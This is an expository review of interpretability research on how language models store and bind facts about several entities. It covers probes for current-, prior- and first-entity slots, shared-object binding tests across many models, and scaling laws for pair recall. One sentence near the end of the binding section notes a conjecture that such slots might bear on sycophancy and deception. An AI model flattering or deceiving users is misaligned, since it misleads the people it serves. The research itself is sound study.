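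It is unclear from the geometry whether the first place is just one end of a scale. Dai and colleagues could move the model's answer through most of a seven-item list by shifting along a single direction, which fits a scale well. But in Zhou's lists of four facts, the four places form a tetrahedron, so each lies partly in a direction of its own. Both descriptions could be right, because the two studies looked at different tokens and Dai and colleagues kept only the two strongest directions.

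Removing the first-entity latent's direction while the model processes a story with at least three characters would help show whether the latent is a dedicated marker or reads one end of a shared scale. If it is a dedicated marker, the model should lose track of the first character but still tell the second from the third. If it reads one end of a shared scale, the model should start to confuse the second and third as well.

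## Storing the current, previous and first entity at one word

An order code or a binding label lets a model retrieve a fact from the words that stated it. If a text describes Alice as tall and then Bob as cool, the model can retrieve "tall" from the words about Alice when someone asks about her, so no single word has to hold facts about both people. But some questions, such as whether two neighbouring characters in a list have opposite traits, would be easier to answer if one word did.

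Bogdan and Lindsey (April 2026) looked for words where a language model stores facts about several entities at once, mostly in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers. When a text described Alice and then Bob, their probes could read Alice's trait from the model's activations at the words about Bob. They report that the model encodes her trait there in a separate set of directions, which they call a slot. The current-entity slot holds the trait of the character being described, and the prior-entity slot holds the trait of the character described before that.

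These slots depend on which character the text is currently about. Alice's height is in the current-entity slot while the text is about her and in the prior-entity slot once it is about Bob. A label such as "first entity" would stay with the same character throughout.

### The multi-slot probe

The data came from 10,000 prompts. In each prompt, a user presents eight characters for a story, and each character has one of 15 traits, such as athletic, patient or honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote descriptions that imply the trait. For example, one character watches raindrops run down windows and keeps smooth stones in a pocket. Because the trait is only implied, a probe can't succeed just by detecting a word like "patient".

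For the analysis, each description has four sentences. Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the layer 45 residual stream at the full stop of each sentence, which gave 32 vectors per prompt. Early tests had suggested that full stops carry the traits more clearly than random words do.

An ordinary probe isn't well suited to this question. At Bob's full stops there may be two traits to read, his own and Alice's, and "Alice is tall" may have a different direction there than it had at her own full stops. The multi-slot probe therefore has K linear classifiers, each of which can learn a different way of encoding the 15 traits. It also has one router for each place in the list, which chooses between the classifiers. To read the trait of character e from the activation h at position t, it computes

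α(e, t) = softmax(R_eᵀ h_t)

z(k, t) = W_kᵀ h_t, for k = 1, …, K

p(e, t) = softmax(Σ_k α_k(e, t) · z(k, t))

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If Alice comes first and Bob second, reading Alice's trait at one of Bob's full stops works like this:

1. Each classifier W_k scores the 15 traits.
2. The router for the first character, R_e, decides from the same activation how much weight each classifier gets.
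3. The probe adds up the weighted scores and turns them into probabilities for Alice's trait.

Training adjusts the probe's classifiers and routers together, without assigning them roles in advance. One classifier comes to handle the current character and another the previous one only if this division improves the predictions. All eight characters share the same classifiers, so each slot has to work for characters with different names.

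At each full stop, the probe predicts the trait of every character described so far. That makes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 predictions per prompt. Bogdan and Lindsey trained the probe on 80 per cent of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

### What the probe found

With four classifiers, the probe was nearly always right about the current character and usually right about the previous one. Accuracy dropped steeply for earlier characters, except the first, whose trait the probe could still read late in the passage.

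The routers consistently used one classifier for the current character and another for the previous one. The two classifiers' weights were almost uncorrelated (r = .11), so they read different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested whether one classifier might be a rotated copy of the other. If it were, traits with similar weights in one slot should also have similar weights in the other, but the similarities between traits had a correlation of only .34 across the two slots.

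Some of this difference may come from the probe's training. Both traits are present at Bob's full stops, so training makes each classifier less sensitive to the trait that the other one detects. The probe's accuracy is probably stronger evidence for separate slots than this difference. If "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" had exactly the same direction, a linear probe could detect two traits at Bob's full stops but couldn't identify which one was Bob's.

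The routers could also have created the pattern, since they can favour some characters over others. To check, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate classifier for each of the 144 combinations of character and position, using no routers and sharing nothing between classifiers. The results showed the same pattern, including the lasting trace of the first character. Overall accuracy was lower, at 50.3 per cent compared with 56.3, as expected when each classifier has much less data.

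The current and prior slots also appeared in conversations where a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. A further slot held older characters introduced by the current speaker, so it held the assistant's characters during the assistant's turns and the user's during the user's turns. Characters described by the user stayed readable slightly longer. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that the additional slots vary between model families and depend on the format of the text, while the current and prior slots appeared in every format they tested.

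The slots could also cause researchers to mislabel SAE latents. Suppose a latent fires when the previous character is tall. It would fire on Bob's description, which doesn't mention height. Automatic labelling usually relies on the words around where a latent fires, so it might name this latent after something in Bob's description.

### The trace of the first character

The lasting trace includes facts about the first character, such as "athletic", which the probe can still predict deep into the passage. A marker that only identified the character as first would be the same in every prompt and couldn't help the probe choose among 15 traits.

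The trace also differs from the first-entity latents in TinyModel because it is present while the text describes someone else, whereas those latents fire when the text mentions the first entity again.

The model may still store the fact in a generic way. The same classifiers are used for prompts with many different names, so the one that reads the first character's trait must work for George as well as for Victoria. In the conversations, one slot held the first character's trait at all later turns, though it also seemed to hold the traits of other earlier characters, particularly characters introduced by the other speaker. So "the first character is athletic" may have a direction that doesn't depend on the name. Such a direction would be more like the "owned by first entity" mark on Tim's hammer than like a mark on Tim.

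The routers provide weak evidence that the model also records the order of the characters. The router for the third character must select the current slot during that character's description, the prior slot during the fourth character's, and another slot after that. Its only input is the activation, so the activation must contain some information about how far the list has progressed. However, this information could be position in the text, since later characters are also described later in the text.

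Several explanations would fit the lasting trace:

- The model may have a feature for the first entity and use it to copy that character's trait forward.
- The first place in a list is the easiest to find, so an attention head may simply retrieve the first character's trait more reliably than the others.
- The model may treat the opening of any text as important background, whether or not it introduces a character.

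Opening the list with a detailed description of a place would help show whether the model preserves the first character or whatever opens the list. If information about the place persists and information about the first person doesn't, the model is probably preserving the opening.

It's also unclear whether the model uses the trace for anything. In the patching and steering experiments, the characters of interest came second or later, so these experiments provide no evidence about the first one.

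### The evidence on model size

Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probing in two other models. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over all characters and positions.

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

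These averages are low because most of the 144 predictions are about older characters. Only 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. A probe that was always right about the current character and guessed the rest would score about 27 per cent, assuming the traits in a list are independent. One that was also always right about the previous character would score about 46 per cent. The results for one and two slots are close to these values in all three models.

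The older characters account for the remaining 84 predictions. Qwen3-32B's four-slot probe was right 56.3 per cent of the time overall, so it must have been right about the older characters at least 25 per cent of the time, even if it made no mistakes about the current and previous ones. Chance is about 7 per cent. The same calculation gives a minimum of 15 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B and 16 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

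The gap between the two Qwen models grows from 1.0 percentage point with one slot to 2.9, 4.5 and 6.0 points as more slots are added. Bogdan and Lindsey take this as a sign that larger models represent entities beyond the current one more strongly, at least when comparing these two. That reading is reasonable, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend or to determine whether the change is gradual, where it starts, or whether it continues above 32 billion parameters.

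Llama's results are some evidence against a simple effect of size. It has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, yet its score with four slots is much closer to Qwen3-0.6B's. A third slot, which mainly helps with older characters and especially the first, adds 7.2 points in Qwen3-32B, 5.6 in Qwen3-0.6B and only 4.4 in Llama. Llama comes from a different family, so its training may explain the difference. The choice of layer could also matter, since a trait may be easier to read in some layers than in others.

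Small gaps may also be noise. Llama's score rose to 53.8 per cent with six slots and then fell to 51.3 with seven, although a probe with an extra classifier should do at least as well by ignoring it. If training the probe can change scores by more than two points, the Qwen gaps with one and two slots aren't very informative. The 6.0-point gap with four slots is more convincing. A larger model also has a wider residual stream, which gives a linear probe more numbers to work with.

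The table doesn't give a separate figure for the first character. Bogdan and Lindsey describe Qwen3-0.6B as having only the current and prior slots, but a third slot still improved its predictions, so the model seems to keep some information about older characters. A more useful comparison would test several model sizes from one family at the same relative layer, train the probe several times for each, and report accuracy for the first character separately.

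### Who came next and whose traits conflict

To test whether the model uses the prior-entity slot, Bogdan and Lindsey ran experiments of 200 trials each on shorter lists of six characters. In their example, Zed comes first and Elaine last, with "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." in between.

In one experiment, the model was asked who came after Alice. An attention head could find the answer by searching for words that store the information "the previous character is Alice", which would lead it to Bob. This head would resemble an induction head, a well-known type of attention head that continues repeated patterns, but it would work with characters instead of words. For example, if "John Smith" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely after the next "John".

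The test used a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so that David came after Alice. The activations at Bob's and David's words in this list replaced those in the original. The words are the same in both lists, but their activations differ because different characters come before them. As predicted, the patch moved the model away from "Bob" and towards "David".

Most of the effect came from patching the keys, which determine where attention goes, rather than the values, which determine what it copies. This fits the idea that the model uses the prior-entity slot to find the right character, then reads the name from that character's own words. But the swap also changes Alice's place in the list, so the patch may not isolate the slot completely.

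In another experiment, the researchers asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. They used steering rather than patching, because copying Bob's activations from a list in which Alice was uncool might transfer a conflict the model had already detected, instead of giving it the two traits to compare.

First, they averaged the activations at trait words over 1,000 lists, grouped by the trait of the previous character. This gave a vector v_prior(x) for each trait x. At Bob's word "cool" they then added

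Δ = 0.1 · (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

This should make the model represent the character before Bob as uncool instead of tall, while still representing Bob as cool. They used a factor of 0.1 because they steered at every layer, and stronger steering seemed to damage the representation of Bob. The model's output then sometimes gave his trait as unknown.

When Bogdan and Lindsey added Δ at the input to the feed-forward layers, the model became more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting Δ made it less likely to do so. Adding Δ to the keys and values at the same word did not induce a conflict. They conclude that the feed-forward layers read both traits at Bob's word and compute whether the traits conflict.

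The opposite effects of adding and subtracting Δ are important. When the researchers steered Alice's own words instead, both directions made "yes" more likely, which suggests that this steering merely disturbed the model. Adding an unrelated trait to Bob's prior-entity slot would be another useful control, because a change from "tall" to "brave" shouldn't create a conflict with "cool".

### Questions the prior-entity slot does not help with

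The prior-entity slot seems to play little or no role in ordinary recall. The patching test on whether anyone in a list is tall had already suggested this, since changing Bob's words barely affected the answer.

Asking for a name gave the same result. The researchers swapped the traits of Alice and Carol in a second list and had the original model complete "The tall character is named". Patching in the words about Alice and Carol changed the name the model gave, but patching in the words about Bob and David, which contain copies of the swapped traits, did not. Steering the prior-entity directions also had no effect when the model had to recite the full list.

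In these tests, Alice's own words were still available and contradicted the copy at Bob's words. The results therefore show that the model uses the original when the two disagree, but not whether it would ignore the copy if the original were missing. In normal text, attention can return to the original whenever it's needed, so training may put little pressure on the model to use the copy for recall. Removing Alice's trait from her own words, while leaving Bob's unchanged, would test whether the copy can serve as a backup.

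*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap between what a model reports and the binding it uses. The study tested how Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3 represent who does what to whom, using sentences in which, for example, a doctor either treats someone or is treated. Probes on the full residual stream read the roles almost perfectly. Probes on the "workspace", a small part of the residual stream that a separate method can translate into words, did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size.

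In two of the three models, steering along a role direction at the same places still changed who the model said was acting. But it tended to make a name more or less likely regardless of that person's role in the sentence, so there was no sign that it changed the binding itself. Although this doesn't test the prior-entity slot, it shows that a researcher can steer an answer about a relation without changing how the model represents that relation. That is a reason to include the additional control in the conflict experiment.

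Dawlah and colleagues also removed the most active workspace directions. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only model in which this specifically damaged binding. They caution that it could differ from the smaller Gemma model because of its size or its instruction tuning.

### Two bindings on one word

A model can usually avoid the limits of the prior-entity slot by looking back at the original words. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore wrote sentences in which the original word itself belongs to two people:

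"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

What does Bob prepare? The answer is drinks. The two sentences contain four facts:

| | prepares | consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | food | drinks |
| Bob | drinks | food |

Determining the answer requires both the name and the verb. Bob goes with both food and drinks, and so does "prepares", but only the combination of Bob and "prepares" leads to drinks.

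Attention can't look ahead, so the words "Alice prepares" can't contain "food". The natural place to join them is at "food" or just after it, where the model also has to join "Bob consumes". Suppose it simply adds up the names and verbs there:

Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

It would get the same sum at "drinks", and the two words would be useless for answering the question. This is the same binding problem as with red squares and blue circles, but at a single word.

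The researchers wrote 100 pairs of sentences like this and asked about all four facts in each pair, making 400 prompts. They supplied the start of the answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", and looked only at the next word. This technique, called prefilling, prevents the model from reasoning in writing before it answers. They excluded answers that named neither of the two objects. Every model they report gave a valid answer to at least 79 per cent of the prompts. Random guessing between the two objects would be right half the time.

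Two control conditions stated the same facts without putting so much on one word.

| Condition | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." | Many models often failed |
| Separated | "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." | Most models were nearly perfect |
| Flipped | "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." | Much better than with a shared object |

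The flipped condition is the more informative control because it also has two people and one object in each sentence. However, "food" comes first, so the model can store "food, prepared" at Alice's name and "food, consumed" at Bob's. Models do better in this condition, which makes it unlikely that they fail just because the sentences are compact or repeat words.

A score of 75 per cent isn't good evidence that a model can handle the shared object. Say a model stores only the nearest person and verb at each object. It would link food to "Bob consumes" and drinks to "Alice consumes", so it would always be right about what each person consumes. On the two questions about preparing it would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Its average would be

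(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75

although it never stored two bindings on one word. Results for the separate questions are therefore important, and these did differ. One of the four questions had consistently lower accuracy than the others.

Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the comparison, was barely better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B-A22B also made frequent mistakes, as did some closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

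Within each family, the more capable model did better. Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-235B-A22B beat Qwen3-32B. Most of these comparisons don't show the effect of size alone. Anthropic and Google don't publish these models' parameter counts. Qwen3-235B-A22B has more total parameters than Qwen3-32B but uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, so it isn't clearly the larger model for this purpose. Newer models also differ in training data and methods.

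### How the frontier models might succeed

The results for Claude and Gemini consist only of their answers, so they provide no direct evidence of how these models solve the task. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities:

- **Combined vectors.** The model may compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector and "Bob consumes" into another, and store both at "food". Each would have its own direction, so the sum at "food" would differ from the sum at "drinks".
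- **Slots.** The model may put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot at "food", and "Bob" and "consumes" in another. Being in the same slot would link a person to a verb.
- **Neighbouring tokens.** The model may store "Alice prepares" at "food" and "Bob consumes" at the full stop after it, so that no single token needs to hold both.

They see some support for combined vectors in Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding ID vectors. As they read it, the vector that ties Alice to "food" depends partly on the verb, so "Alice prepares food" and "Alice consumes food" give somewhat different vectors.

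Slots would need fewer directions than giving every combination of name and verb its own direction. For 20 names and 20 verbs, the combinations would take 400 directions, while two slots, each with its own direction for every name and verb, would take 80. Qwen3-32B already has separate slots for the current and previous character, so the slot explanation might require only a modest change. But it would also require the model to use the slots for recall, which Qwen3-32B doesn't seem to do with its slot for the previous character.

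Patching could distinguish some of these explanations in an open model that passes the test. If the model spreads the facts over neighbouring tokens, replacing the activation at "food" should change the answer about Alice but not the answer about Bob. If the model uses slots, researchers should be able to swap the two names without changing the verbs, using the same vectors for any pair of verbs. If it uses combined vectors, changing the person would require a different vector for each verb.

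A generic label for each sentence could also solve the task. The model could find "Bob prepares" in the second sentence, read the label "second", and use it to find "drinks". It would need only one label at each object, which is similar to how models seem to number statements in simple lists. The poor results suggest that most of the models don't combine these steps reliably on this task, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

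No published work appears to have repeated the test on models newer than Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers would have to change the method for newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no longer accepts prefilled answers, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject changes to temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Bogdan and Lindsey had set it to zero.

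A researcher could instead turn reasoning off and ask for a one-word answer. Claude Opus 5 allows this at most settings. But according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't turn reasoning off in Opus 5.5 or in Claude Fable 5.1. A correct answer from either of those two models would therefore be weak evidence that it can store two bindings on one word.

Written reasoning may remove the need to store several entities at one word. A model that can write before it answers could restate the facts as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Each object then appears once for each person, as in the separated condition, which most models handle nearly perfectly. Reasoning could also help with older characters, because mentioning one again would make it the current entity. Bogdan and Lindsey make both points but didn't test them. Their experiments cover only what a model can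 do without writing intermediate steps.

They also conjecture that separate slots could help a model represent a user's beliefs alongside its own, which might matter for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception.

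## How many pairs a model can recall at once

A sentence like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is hard because the model has to link one word, "food", to both Alice and Bob. In a long list of simple facts, each link has its own words, but the model has to keep many more links apart. In a September 2026 preprint that is still under review, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how long such a list can get before recall breaks down. No other study seems to have measured this limit across so many models.

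### The task and the two capacity scores

Each test text contains K pairs of an entity and a one-token task, then D tokens of unrelated filler, then a question about one of the entities. The answer counts as correct if the model scores the right task above every other task in the pool. A random guess is right 4 per cent of the time.

To compare models, the researchers rescale recall p(K) so that it runs from 1 at a single pair to 0 at chance:

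r(K) = (p(K) − 0.04) / (p(1) − 0.04)

They then look for the load at which r(K) drops to one half, and they do this in two ways. The score k* is simply the smallest tested load at which r(K) is below one half. The other score, K50, comes from fitting the curve

r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^β)

where β sets how steeply recall falls. Since k* can only be one of the tested loads, it can exaggerate a small difference between two models or hide it. K50 can take any value, but it needs a full recall curve, and the preprint has these for only 12 models.

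For a model that recalls a single pair 96 per cent of the time, the halfway point is 50 per cent recall. A model can reach this easily when the list is short, even if it remembers only which tasks the list contained and not whose they were. If the tasks are all different, such a model will be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so its k* will be 2 or 3. A k* of 3 is therefore weak evidence that a model can bind anything.

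Recall at a fixed load of eight pairs is more informative. Without filler, the four models with a k* below 8 were right 27 to 38 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight listed tasks. A model that reliably recalled one pair and guessed among the other seven tasks would be right 25 per cent of the time, and one that recalled two pairs would be right 37.5 per cent of the time. These models therefore probably bind only one or two of the eight pairs. The four models with a k* of 16 or more were right 70 to 96 per cent of the time.

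### A power law for models up to 3 billion parameters

For small models, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that capacity grows with the number of parameters N:

K50 = c · N^0.82

They fitted this law to 11 models from four families (OPT, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2), all with at most 3 billion parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.73, so size accounts for nearly three quarters of the variation. They left out a twelfth model, OLMo-2-1B, because it had not fallen to the halfway point even at 64 pairs, the largest load they tested.

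Doubling the number of parameters multiplies K50 by 2^0.82, or about 1.8. According to the preprint, the line gives 0.14 pairs for a model with 4.98 million parameters. From there one can work out the rest:

K50 at 1 billion ≈ 0.14 × (1,000 / 4.98)^0.82 ≈ 11 pairs

The same arithmetic gives about 5 pairs at 410 million parameters and 25 at 2.8 billion. These are estimates from a fitted line, and real models can be far from it. For example, OPT-1.3B has a K50 of 38.1, while the line gives about 13.

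The exponent is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.674 to 1.251, so doubling the size could multiply capacity by 1.6 to 2.4. The interval accounts for similarities between models from the same family, but four families is a very small sample. The researchers also found the law after looking at the data, and nobody has yet tested it on new models.

The line shouldn't be extended far in either direction. Below about 55 million parameters, it gives less than one pair, which is impossible because r(1) is 1 by definition. For a model with a trillion parameters, it gives about 3,000 pairs, but that model would be more than 300 times the size of the largest one in the fit.

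A high K50 doesn't guarantee reliable recall either. The fitted values of β range from 0.5 to 1.8, and models with a higher K50 tend to have flatter curves. On such a curve, the load at which a model still retains a share q of its single-pair performance is

K_q = K50 · ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

A model with a higher K50 can still recall fewer pairs reliably. A model with a K50 of 20 and a β of 0.6, for example, would retain 80 per cent of its performance only up to 2 pairs, while one with a K50 of 10 and a β of 1.8 would do so up to nearly 5. The preprint derives the general condition for such a reversal but doesn't report an actual case. If larger models also tend to have flatter curves, size would help reliable recall less than the exponent of 0.82 suggests.

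The trend doesn't depend on the halfway point. The area under the recall curve, which needs no threshold, also grows with model size across all 12 models.

### The sweep to 12 billion parameters

The power law looks much less certain given the preprint's broader sweep of 30 models, which uses k* and includes models with up to 12 billion parameters.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | k* |
|---|---|---|
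| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24 or more, 16 |

Pythia's capacity barely changes as its size grows 29-fold. At 12 billion parameters its k* is 4, while the fitted line would give about 83 pairs. In Qwen2.5, the larger models recall more pairs than the smallest, although the 7-billion-parameter model recalls fewer than the 3-billion-parameter model.

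Ravulapalli and Chadha think the difference has to do with the training recipe, by which they mean everything that changed between generations of models, including data, tokenizer, optimiser and architecture. They count a recipe as old if it predates 2023. The median k* is 3 for the 17 older models and 16 for the 12 newer ones. They excluded Pythia-70M, which recalled even a single pair only 7 per cent of the time. The gap remains when they treat each family as one data point, but there are only ten families and they differ in many ways, so it's impossible to tell which part of the recipe matters.

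Exceptions include OLMoE, a newer model with a k* of only 6, and OPT-6.7B, an older one with a k* of 24. Fine-tuning seems to make no difference, at least in OLMo-2-7B, where k* was 16 in the base model and after every later stage of training.

A k* of 24 means "24 or more", because the researchers had only 24 entity names to use. OPT-6.7B, Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-1-7B all reached this limit, so their true capacities could be well above 24 and could differ a lot from each other. The limit doesn't affect lower values, such as Pythia's.

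The recipe effect disappears in the small-model data. When the researchers predicted K50 from both size and recipe across the 11 models, the estimated effect of recipe was small and its interval included zero. But only three of them have newer recipes, and none of the three is larger than 1.5 billion parameters. In the sweep, Qwen2.5-0.5B has the same k* as a typical older model. Recipe may only make a difference in larger models, which the K50 data don't include.

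The two measurements also disagree about particular models. All three GPT-2 models have a k* of 3 in the sweep, but the GPT-2 family couldn't reliably recall even one pair in the later measurements. Removing these models raises the older median from 3 to 4, so the gap between recipes remains. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 in the sweep, but with a K50 of 38.1 it should still have been above the halfway point at 24 pairs. Details of the test other than the number of pairs must therefore matter a good deal, and I would put more weight on trends within one measurement than on comparisons between the two.

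Feng and Steinhardt found that swapping binding vectors works better in larger models in several families, including Pythia. If both results hold, larger Pythia models have more reliable labels for a few pairs, but not more labels. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same experiment.

### What filler text does

Filler makes recall worse even when there is only one pair to recall. Adding 256 tokens of filler lowered single-pair recall in the 12 small models by a median of 14 percentage points. The loss ranged from 2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 54 in Pythia-410M.

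Whether filler also reduces capacity depends on which single-pair score is used to calculate it. K50 typically fell to 54 per cent of its earlier value when calculated from the score without filler, but only to 96 per cent when calculated from the score with filler.

Let b be chance, C₀ the single-pair recall without filler and C_D the single-pair recall with it. The share of above-chance recall that survives at a single pair is

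g = (C_D − b) / (C₀ − b)

Let r_D(K) be recall with filler, rescaled by C_D. Rescaling the same recall by C₀ instead gives exactly g · r_D(K). This second curve is lower at every load, so it falls to one half at a smaller load. The table shows this with invented numbers for a model in which filler removes a third of above-chance recall at every load.

| Pairs | Recall without filler | Recall with filler |
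|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Without filler, the halfway point between the model's single-pair score and chance is 0.50, which the model reaches at eight pairs. With filler, the halfway point drops to 0.35, but the model still reaches it at eight pairs. Filler has made lists of every length harder by the same proportion, including a list of one. If 0.50 were the standard in both cases, the model's capacity would appear to halve, because with filler it reaches that score at four pairs.

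Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their results are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it. Their tests with eight pairs suggest that it is incomplete. With 256 tokens of filler, all eight models in that test scored between 10 and 31 per cent, including the four that had scored at least 70 per cent without filler. If filler only lowered the single-pair score, that score would have to drop to about 43 per cent or less in all four to explain these results. Among the 12 small models, only Pythia-410M lost that much. In the stronger models, filler probably lowers recall more for long lists than for short ones.

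For practical purposes, the absolute score matters more than either version of K50. A user who needs 90 per cent recall can't use a model whose single-pair recall is 85 per cent, however slowly its recall declines as more pairs are added.

### Lost or out of reach

When a model fails to recall a pair, accuracy alone can't show whether it lost the pair or stored it but couldn't retrieve it. This is true however many pairs the model is given, so even a full recall curve doesn't justify calling K50 a storage capacity.

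Probes give some evidence that access is part of the problem. In *Legible Failures*, probes could sometimes identify the right task when the model's answer was wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha also report that a probe at the question identified the right task 51 to 86 per cent of the time in five models. Much of the information therefore reaches the question, but this result doesn't show how much of it the model fails to use.

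The best evidence on how many pairs a model can recall at once comes from a related task, the N-back task, which is a standard memory test for people. The model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on this task. Performance fell as N grew, and most mistakes involved lures, where the same letter had appeared nearby but not N places earlier.

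A model could make these mistakes because its attention lands on the wrong letter, or because it finds the right one and then confuses it with others. Several of Gong's results favour the second explanation:

- When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads were still looking at the right letter in at least 84 per cent of cases.
- With N = 2, a probe separated true matches from lures almost perfectly, although the model's own answers barely did.
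- Making the heads' attention sharper hardly helped. Removing half of the information about which letters stood at the other positions helped in 42 of 43 comparisons.

The last result is the most convincing because the intervention changed the model's behaviour. Gong measured performance with d′, which is 0 at chance and rises as the model better separates matches from non-matches. For Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, removing the competing letters raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, while removing random directions barely changed it.

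The model therefore had the information, but other letters interfered with its use. The same could well happen with lists of people and tasks, although N-back tests memory for where a letter appeared, not for which fact belongs to whom. The N-back results also show that size alone doesn't remove the problem. Qwen2.5-14B did very well at N = 1, but its d′ was only 1.15 at N = 6.

### List position and overlapping vectors

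One possible reason models confuse entities is that the entities' vectors point in similar directions. Across the 29 models in the sweep, those with less overlap between entity vectors tended to have a higher k*. But models from the same family aren't independent evidence, and the comparison between older and newer recipes became uncertain once Ravulapalli and Chadha took families into account. They also no longer have the script that produced the overlap measurements, so they can't check which tokens it used.

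Within individual models, adding overlap to list position barely improved predictions of errors. The researchers scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer, so random guessing scores 0.5. Position alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843, and adding overlap changed the score by −0.0005 to +0.0048.

Overlap didn't predict the wrong answers either. When a model gave another entity's task, that entity had the most similar vector in 12 to 19 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The wrong answers also didn't come from neighbours in the list more often than chance. *Mixing Mechanisms* did report near misses, but in experiments that changed the model's activations.

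The models recalled early pairs best, and their recall did not improve again at the end of the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha suggest that the 256 tokens of filler before the question may have removed the usual advantage of the last pairs, but they haven't tested this. If models lose the first pair only after all the others, a model with a very low capacity may still handle the first entity in a text well.

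Models represent position strongly, and this affects measurements of overlap. In seven of eight models, the average vector for each place in the list accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation between entity vectors. Once the researchers subtracted these averages, the entities hardly overlapped. In Pythia-1.4B, the share due to position rose from 15 to 99 per cent during training. However, entities later in the list also come later in the text, so these results don't show whether models encode an entity's order in the list or its token position.

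These results are compatible with Gong's finding about interference. The overlap measurements concern the entity tokens, which the model processes before it has seen the tasks, whereas Gong removed information about the competing letters. Two entities could have clearly different vectors while their attributes still interfere when the model answers.

### Recalling every pair correctly

Ravulapalli and Chadha ask about one pair per text, but many tasks need several facts at once. For example, an assistant that books a trip for eight people with different diets has to get all eight diets right. The average score on single questions doesn't determine how often a model recalls every pair correctly.

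If p_j is the probability of recalling pair j, and R is the event that the model recalls all m pairs, then

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p_j)) ≤ P(R) ≤ min p_j

Suppose the model recalls each of the eight diets correctly 95 per cent of the time. If its mistakes always happen on the same trips, it gets all eight right on 95 per cent of trips. If no trip has more than one mistake, 8 × 5 = 40 per cent of trips have one, so it gets all eight right on 60 per cent. If the mistakes are independent, it gets all eight right on 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, of trips.

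K50 is a poor guide to how many facts a model can reliably recall at once. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of recalling each of eight pairs, and its mistakes are independent, it will recall the whole list correctly about once in 256 attempts. To get a perfect list at least 95 per cent of the time, however the mistakes combine, it is enough for the model to recall each pair with a probability of at least 1 − 0.05/8, or about 99.4 per cent.

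Asking for several answers at once may also make each one less likely to be right. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models texts that listed values for 46 keys and varied how many keys the models had to report on. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report on two keys, but less than 5 per cent of its answers were right when it had to report on all 46. Later values replaced earlier ones in these texts, so the test involved more than simple recall. But the texts stayed the same length, so length is unlikely to explain the drop. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's test, longer lists also mean longer texts.

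### What the architecture allows

The transformer architecture doesn't seem to limit recall to a few pairs. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can return the value for any one of N keys if its width grows in proportion to log N. Going from a thousand pairs to a million would double the required width. However, the proof relies on weights constructed by hand and doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

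Some evidence suggests that training can produce a solution when the task requires one. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, while a range of much larger pretrained models get worse as the load rises.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained small transformers on their own task. One with 4.98 million parameters learned to handle about 3.7 pairs, 26 times what the power law predicts for its size. The factor of 26 doesn't mean much, because the 3.7 comes from how many training runs succeeded at each load, not from a recall curve. But the result does show that a tiny model can learn to bind several pairs. So a low K50 in a pretrained model may reflect what it learned from ordinary text more than what its architecture could do.

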